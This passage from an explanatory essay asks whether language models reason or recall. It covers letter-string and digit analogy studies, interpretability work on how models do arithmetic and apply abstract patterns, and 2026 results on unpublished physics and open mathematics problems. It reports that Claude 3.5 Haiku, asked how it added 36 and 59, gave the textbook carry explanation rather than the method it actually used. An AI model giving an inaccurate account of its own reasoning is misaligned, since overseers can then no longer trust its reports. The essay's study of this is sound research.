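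Lewis and Mitchell conclude in a University of Amsterdam press release, *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), that "GPT models often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". In their paper, they are more cautious and say the models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning. The results with symbols in the grids support this more cautious conclusion.

### Analogy or counting

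Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to both sets of critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), and a journal published a revised version in 2025. They argue that solving analogies in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions in a list, which takes precise counting, and that language models were known to count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, a skill that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Similarly, a person who can solve an analogy will fail if it is printed too small for them to read.

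To test this explanation, they used Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet and a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. In one problem, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver must change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, which were 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second. It identified the increase of two in the last position and used another program to find the letter two places after f. This gave the right answer, k w b t. Nobody had told it to use code or consider positions.

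Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. In the first version of the reply, GPT-4 with code made 50 errors on 120 problems, an accuracy of 58%, which did not differ significantly from that of about 200 people recruited online. Several controls support the conclusion that running code made the difference:

- When the researchers told the version with code not to use it, its accuracy was 22.5%.
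- When GPT-4 could write out its reasoning but not run programs, it improved somewhat but remained well below people.
- A new scrambled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 had not memorised answers to Hodel and West's published problems.

GPT-4 still had to find the rule itself, since the programs mainly looked up positions and letters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could recognise and apply these rules once it had the positions as numbers. It had turned an unfamiliar problem into a more familiar one about numbers, and Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms.

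However, "human level" was not a high standard in this experiment. On problems with steps of two letters, people averaged 51.5% and GPT-4 with code scored 50% (30 of 60). Its results also varied by type of problem. It solved none of the 20 problems that required replacing an out-of-place letter, although 16 of its answers fitted a valid alternative rule. It got nine of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on, because it used a step of one and did not check with code.

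Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that these problems require counting. They argue that a solver only has to understand "next" and "previous" and look at the list in the prompt to find the letter after b, without knowing that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately excluded arithmetic with letter positions when they developed these puzzles, because they wanted to study analogy in general.

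### What the comprehension checks can settle

Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks bear directly on the disagreement. Lewis and Mitchell asked each model to name the letter after or before a given letter in the altered alphabets. For pairs of letters affected by the reordering, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time. It was always right with symbols. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did worse. When two letters had moved, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in only 49% of the affected cases, so some of its failures may have come from not understanding the altered alphabet.

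Trouble finding the next or previous letter can't explain GPT-4's results. If each problem took two such steps and GPT-4 got each step right 97% of the time, it would solve 94% of the problems. With five steps, it would solve 86%. It actually solved 45% of the simplest problems.

But the checks gave the model the relation to apply, whereas the solver of an analogy has to discover it. For example, if k changes to w in the scrambled alphabet, the solver must notice that w comes straight after k. Webb and colleagues tested something close to this by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, for distances from two places back to two places forward. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. Choosing at random among those five distances would give 20%, so it must often have named distances outside that range. If it had recognised every pair of neighbours, it would have scored about 40%, assuming that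 each distance was equally common.

GPT-4 could thus find the next letter when asked, but usually couldn't report that one letter directly followed another. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4, so the comparison isn't exact. Whether this counts as a failure of analogy depends on which skills one considers part of analogy. Recognising how two things are related is central to it, so it seems generous to call this an auxiliary demand when the letters are neighbours. Difficulty with counting better explains failures on steps of two letters, which Hodel and West used throughout and which made up half of Webb's test. It explains less of the failure on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which used neighbouring letters.

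The counting explanation doesn't apply to the digit matrices, which involve no alphabet. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, yet its accuracy fell by 33 points when the blank moved. The published reply deals only with letter strings. Some other auxiliary demand, such as having to fill a gap in the middle of a text, may explain the fall, but running code on letter positions provides no evidence for that.

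### Children and symbol alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues compared language models with 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults. Each person solved five short analogies in the Latin alphabet, then the same types of problem in Greek letters and in an invented list of symbols. The researchers chose rules that children should know, such as moving one place along the alphabet or repeating a letter, and told the children that the unfamiliar letters were a secret code.

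| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate than the children with ordinary letters but much less accurate with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more in an alphabet they had never used than in their own. Accuracy with ordinary letters alone therefore doesn't show whether a solver depends on them.

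The researchers also asked the models for the letters one or two places before and after a given one. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies was 22 points lower with symbols than with Latin letters. As with GPT-4, being able to find neighbouring letters wasn't enough to solve the analogies. Llama had trouble with the symbol list in both tests, so it may well have failed the symbol analogies because it didn't know the order.

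Another test gave the models one rule at a time. All four could repeat letters or symbols in any alphabet, but they had trouble moving two places forward or any distance backward in the symbol list. This agrees with the earlier studies, in which GPT-3 could delete a repeated letter in a scrambled alphabet and GPT-4 could solve grids of symbols. These models could apply rules about sameness to unfamiliar objects, but they did much worse with rules that depend on an unfamiliar order. The ability to apply sameness rules would fit the argument in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) that models develop internal components for processing symbols.

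The models also copied the change literally in 5% to 21% of their answers, a mistake that none of the adults or children made. For example, if a b becomes a c c, a model might turn g h into g c c instead of g i i. Stevenson and colleagues accept that this answer can be defended.

The comparison was somewhat unequal. The models could write at most ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to work through a problem, while people could look back at the list and take their time. The models' one advantage was a worked example that people did not receive.

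### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work because they wanted to examine claims about simple prompts without examples or written steps. Their findings therefore describe GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering directly.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the same test Webb and colleagues used, with 600 problems for each step size. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort and the others at their providers' default settings. They do not report giving any model a tool for running code.

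| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-4 had solved 21.7% of the problems in this test without code, so this weakness in language models was not permanent. Four of the five newer models also did better than the 51.5% that people had averaged with steps of two letters. On steps of one letter, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at low reasoning effort and 99.2% at high effort.

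The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the step grew from one letter to two, although the rules stayed the same. Qwen lost less than 2 points. With two-letter steps, Qwen solved only 3% of the problems with an out-of-place letter, and GLM solved 7%. GPT-4 with code had also failed on this type of problem, mostly by giving answers that fitted another rule. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem, so some of the newer models' wrong answers may also have fitted another rule.

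GPT-5.4's scores are strong evidence that it could apply these rules to this scrambled alphabet, but it may have trained on discussions of the problems. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet, which Hodel and West had put online in 2023, and the problems were also public. Memorised answers would not easily explain why GPT-5.4 did better with more reasoning effort, but testing it on a new alphabet would be an easy way to settle the question, as it was for GPT-4 with code. The study also left out symbol alphabets, digit matrices and stories, so it doesn't show whether moving the blank would still lower a reasoning model's scores.

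## What the model computes inside

GPT-5.4's high scores on the scrambled alphabet could come from applying a rule or from training on published discussions of the puzzles, and the answers would look the same either way. Every behavioural test has this problem, because more than one procedure always fits a finite set of answers. In the two-digit addition example, three solvers that worked in different ways agreed on 4,400 pairs, but inspecting how they worked would immediately tell them apart. Influence functions link an answer to training documents but don't show what the model does with what it learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the calculation that produces the answer.

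### Heads, neurons and activation patching

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. In "226 − 68 =", a head can copy information about the 226 to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. Each neuron works on one position at a time, responds strongly to certain inputs, and then makes certain next tokens more or less probable. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

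Looking at these parts is not enough to show what they do. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as the answer to a sum, from a model's internal state. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a successful probe proves that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A map of where the attention heads take their information from has a similar weakness.

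Activation patching tests causes directly. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the state of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran "226 − 68 =" with states copied from "21 + 17 =". They score a component's effect by how far the patch shifts the model from the original answer, 158, towards the answer to the other sum, 38:

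$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1$$

where p is the probability of an answer before the patch and q its probability afterwards. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and halves that of 158 from 80% to 40%. The effect is then (3 + 2)/2 − 1 = 1.5. A component that plays no part in the sum scores about 0. A related method, ablation, switches a component off or replaces its state with an average one, to find out whether the model can manage without it.

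### A small network that adds on a circle

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from a single-layer network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the pairs it had not trained on rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

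Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Going past a full turn then takes care of itself. It represents a and b by their sines and cosines and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The logit of each possible answer c is then approximately

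$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where α is a weight and k takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term reaches its maximum at the right answer. One term alone would separate the candidates poorly. The table shows the terms for 100 + 50 with equal weights, for the right answer and for one that is too large by 8:

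| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 (wrong) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first term can hardly tell 37 from 45, but the five together clearly favour 37.

The researchers checked this account in several ways. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow waves of a single frequency, and replacing their states with values calculated from those waves left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its error by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

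They also used the formula to follow the network through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the frequencies, but its results on other pairs stayed poor. The memorised answers faded and the test score jumped only after that. Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the general method was already in place. Networks moved beyond memorising only when training included a pressure towards small parameters, such as weight decay, which shrinks them a little at every step.

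This rule covers every pair the network can receive, but training can also produce others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which other training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits on harder problems.

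### Many narrow rules in Llama

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a comparable algorithm in four ordinary language models, including Llama3-8B, and did not find one. They gave the models sums with numbers up to 1,000, which Llama stores as single tokens. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From the middle layers on, neurons at that position raise the answer's logit. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to get the sums right.

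Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when a result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are equal. No single neuron determines the answer, but several could together. For example, if one neuron favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both. A third neuron favouring results from 140 to 165 would leave only 158.

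The researchers could sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the sums to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had enough relevant neurons, but together those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

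Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". These heuristics can still generalise. There are about 500,000 additions with results up to 1,000, so the model cannot have a neuron for each, and a rule such as "even plus even is even" holds for pairs that never occurred in training. But the heuristics have no obvious way to extend to numbers outside the range the model's neurons cover.

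Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, interpret the evidence differently. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds round as it rises, and propose that the models add by rotation, much like Nanda's network. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 repeats its response every ten numbers and can equally well be described as part of a wave. Neurons that respond to one range of results fit the wave description less naturally.

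### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced similar calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model whose components, called features, are easier to interpret. They identified which features contributed to an answer, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

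For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Their rough size | About 36 plus about 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | 6 and 9 | 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together the paths give the right answer, 95, because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1. Adding the digits without carrying would give 85, but the approximate path rules that out because 85 is too far from 92. When the researchers suppressed the signal that the first number ends in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the signal for the 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

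When asked how it had got 95, the model instead output the textbook explanation, that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model can reproduce this explanation without using the method, so a correct written explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached an answer it gave directly.

The model has memorised the 6 + 9 step, as most adults have, but it uses that step in very different contexts, not only in written sums. The same feature responds in a list of academic references, where the model has to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature also responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6.

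Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found the same kind of reuse in three Llama models. A core set of neurons handles a sum whether it appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. When a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, copying the states of the shared neurons from the successful run repaired more than 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. The researchers take this to mean that the models don't use separate machinery for each format. The result is weaker evidence about why the models failed, because the shared neurons are in the later layers, where a probe can already decode the answer, and copying their states may simply have supplied that answer.

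### Long sums

An approximate path works for two-digit sums because an error of two or three doesn't matter. In a longer sum, a small error in a carry can change a digit. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini that could run code.

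Most of Claude's mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors. The model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. We would expect such mistakes from an estimate that is slightly off, but the researchers studied only the answers, not the models' internals. GPT-5 and Gemini more often lined up the two numbers wrongly. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokens hold three digits each. The ordinary written method of addition would not produce this pattern.

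### ABA and ABB in Llama 3 70B

Arithmetic neurons are tied to particular numbers, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can apply a rule to arbitrary objects. Yang and colleagues, including Taylor Webb from the dispute over letter strings, tested this with two patterns. In ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "cat pen cat", and in ABB it repeats the second. Given two complete examples, Llama 3 70B finished a third correctly 95% of the time. The words were random, so their combinations were very unlikely to be in its training data.

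The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads do this in turn:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the third as an "A" or a "B".
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern over these marks and predict that an A, say, comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up which word is the A in the unfinished example and produce it.

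To test the first two groups, they used pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | To finish | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the patch (ABA) | cat pen cat | sky run sky | oak tin … | oak |
| Supplies the patch (ABB) | pen cat cat | run sky sky | tin oak … | oak |

The first example ends in "cat" in both prompts, but "cat" is an A in one and a B in the other. If a head carries only the word, copying its state from the second prompt to the first should not change the model's answer. If it carries the word's role, the copy should make the model follow ABB on the first prompt and answer "tin". The right answer to both prompts is "oak", so a patch that only transferred an answer could not produce "tin".

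Yang and colleagues measured the switch as

$$s = \big(f^*[\text{tin}] - f^*[\text{oak}]\big) - \big(f[\text{tin}] - f[\text{oak}]\big)$$

where f is a logit before the patch and f* after it. If "tin" trails by 4 before the patch and leads by 3 afterwards, s is 7. A small number of heads had high scores, in the layers and positions that the proposal predicts. A second set of prompts, which kept the rule and swapped the words, picked out the retrieval heads. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads from the same layers had little effect until almost all the heads were gone.

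The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the states of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as approximate and suggest that this could explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on what a problem is about.

### Varied training data and the emergence of abstraction

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns, with one example per problem. They changed the internal state at the end of the example from its average value for one rule to its average value for the other, and counted how often the answer switched. Frequent switching means the network relies on an abstract role.

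| What they varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

The last row shows a shortcut forming. If some words appear only as an A and the rest only as a B, a network can learn which words are which and ignore the pattern. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two groups of words, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies began with a statistical method and developed the abstract one only after much longer training, as Nanda's network had done.

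The design of the network mattered much less. Even a network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%. However, the small transformers reproduced only the first stage of Llama's mechanism, the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the rule without induction or retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules might be needed to produce the rest.

### What examples in the prompt do

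A model might build such a mechanism while it processes the examples in a prompt, or the examples might activate one it already has. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found evidence for the second possibility in three smaller models. Gemma 2-2B solved 17% of ABA problems after one example and 99% after ten. Largely the same attention heads contributed to the answer throughout, but their effect on it grew up to eightfold.

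Wessel then copied the states of these heads from runs with ten examples into runs with fewer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88% with one example, and from 1% to 56% with none. With no examples, the prompt "oak tin" doesn't indicate which rule to apply, and the output was "oak" or "tin" depending on which rule the copied states came from. Copying only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67% with one example and 18% with none, so delivering the answer directly explains only part of the improvement. In Llama 3.1-8B, induction-head states from a prompt with entirely different words worked about as well as those from a prompt with the same words.

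A low score with few examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rule. This may apply to GPT-4's addition in base 9, which also improved greatly with worked examples, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the model to check.

### How far these findings reach

The ABA and ABB patterns require only judging whether two words are the same. The heads in Llama therefore help explain why models did well on sameness rules in the analogy tests, but they don't show that there is a similar mechanism for rules about an unfamiliar order, which models handled much less well. Wessel found the same growth in signal on simple letter strings, but those strings used the ordinary alphabet.

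A model can also use several methods to produce one answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it works out Texas first and then Austin, and replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates at the same time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly acknowledges that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model, and that the paper's methods cannot single out one algorithm.

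Failing to find a rule in a network is weaker evidence than finding one. Small networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier analyses suggested that they did so with a complicated mix of many frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this complexity came from the mathematical tool used to analyse the networks. If each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base, numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Analysed in these terms, the networks turned out to use a simple method much like the one for addition. Some of what looks like a bag of heuristics in a language model could likewise have a simpler description that nobody has found yet.

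The cases researchers choose to study make models look more orderly than they are. Nikankin, Yang and their colleagues searched for mechanisms mainly in problems the models had answered correctly. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

These studies also explain how a model produces a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A model can carry out a general procedure across those written steps even if each step relies on stored facts and narrow rules. People do long addition this way, using a memorised table of single-digit sums and a written method that works for numbers of any length.

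## Problems whose answers were not in the training data

Researchers cannot yet follow a leading model's internal calculations through thousands of written steps, but they can rule out recall as the explanation for a right answer if nobody had written the answer down when developers trained the model. Scientists' unpublished calculations meet this condition, and so do problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Models solved many problems of both kinds in 2026.

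### Three grades of novelty

The newer the problem, the more explanations a right answer rules out:

| Grade | Example | What a right answer rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known problem | A school maths question with new names and numbers | Recall of that answer | Stored solution steps, or a shortcut that works for this type of question |
| New problem that yields to known methods | An unpublished physics calculation | Recall of a complete solution | Finding published methods, adapting them and combining them |
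| Problem that needs a new method | A conjecture that existing techniques cannot settle | Combining known methods alone | A lucky find among many attempts, or an idea that came from people |

The altered questions in GSM-Symbolic were new instances of known problems. New methods are harder to distinguish from known ones. Most new methods consist largely of old ones, and nobody can be sure that known methods are enough to solve a problem until someone has used them to solve it.

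### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Most contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had solved in a recent paper. For example, one paper calculates the Page time, a turning point in how information leaves a black hole, in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is to calculate it in four dimensions. A solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, because they have no exact solution. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

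The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because known techniques are enough to solve them. They tested five agents, language models with software that lets them run programs, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
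| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem and Opus $4.81. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so differences of three or four problems could be due to chance.

Some of the weaker models' mistakes look like the result of copying a published solution. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a paper, although the prompt gave different data. Because the contributors had changed the conditions, a model that reproduced published solutions without adapting them would make such mistakes on most of the test, but GPT-6 Astra evidently did adapt them.

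Solving the problems also relied on memory. Many require detailed formulas that the prompt didn't provide, yet the two best models solved 46 problems without looking anything up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Such memorisation supports generalisation, as it did when small networks used memorised characters in new combinations.

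Some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked to the companies. But leaks can't explain several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers, because the experts' own solutions to those problems were wrong at first. The researchers marked the model's answers wrong until they found the errors and the experts corrected them.

The one problem that no model solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Although the curve is easy to draw from the equation, working backwards is much harder. The solution also involves some play on the terms in the question, so this failure is weak evidence about the models' ability in physics generally.

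*TheoPhysEval* scores only final answers. First Proof, a test that mathematicians set up in early 2026, required full proofs of ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five proofs from OpenAI's model appeared correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent, although one of the six was disputed. Each solved several problems that the other missed. Because the proofs existed only in unreleased papers, this is good evidence that the models could construct proofs, although standard methods may have been enough to prove the lemmas.

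### ARC puzzles and unintended rules

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a solver can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The organisers keep some puzzles secret, so a model can't have memorised their answers, but it may have trained on thousands of public puzzles that use similar ideas.

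A right answer doesn't show that the solver found the intended rule. Suppose the rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example happens to be blue. A solver who keeps the blue shape will be right whenever the largest shape in the new grid is also blue. Models that receive the grids as text can find even more unintended rules. The text represents each colour by a number, so a model could follow a rule about the highest number.

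Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such rules in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They tested the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same style. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

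When the grids were given as text, the models' rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea less often than people's rules did. When the grids were given as images, the models got far fewer answers right, but many of their stated rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy can therefore overstate a model's grasp of the rule with text and understate it with images. The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, which makes them more trustworthy than most explanations. But a model can still state a rule it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying a 1.

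In the newer, interactive puzzles in the series, the solver has to discover the rules of a small game by playing it. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* probably refers to this version, ARC-AGI-3. With a custom adapter, the model's score was nearly perfect. If the adapter only changed how the model received the game and sent its moves, an auxiliary demand caused most of the original shortfall. If it also helped the model explore or keep track of the game, it supplied part of the ability the test was meant to measure.

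### Open problems solved in 2026

A problem can be considered open even though a solution has been published. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős to the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of this help was literature search. In several cases, ChatGPT found a paper that already solved the problem. Finding existing solutions is useful to mathematicians but is not evidence that a model can solve new problems.

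The results that followed can't have come from forgotten papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 that covered 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI classed 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

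Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Tests that score only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, and the small iGSM models sometimes reached the right number through invalid steps. Lean rejects a proof with an invalid step. A model may still use a shortcut to choose what to try next, but not to replace a missing part of the proof.

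A checked proof can still consist entirely of known methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick replaces a curved space with a related object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that rely on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers extremely different. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and adds that human mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. The model did not invent the trick but applied it successfully in two new places, which is hard to do by matching surface features.

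In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas". But he wrote this within three days of the release, before specialists could have checked which ideas were new.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

Perhaps models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a solver can sometimes do by trying many candidates. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as one that sends each point (x, y, z) to another point in space. It says that if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must reverse the first. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the refutation was a single map in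 three dimensions, announced in a 216-character post. To check such a map, one only has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. But the map doesn't show whether finding it took a new idea or a long search.

Most of the 2026 results are not counterexamples, which make up only 78 (21%) of OpenAI's 372 results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so models don't seem to depend on counterexamples more than people do. How widely a problem is discussed is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, but few of these problems are likely to have already had forgotten solutions,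 because they are so widely discussed.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

A closer look at one result shows how hard it is to separate known steps from new ones. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert space, which one can think of as the set of infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The length of a list is

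$$\|x\| = \sqrt{|x_1|^2 + |x_2|^2 + |x_3|^2 + \dots}$$

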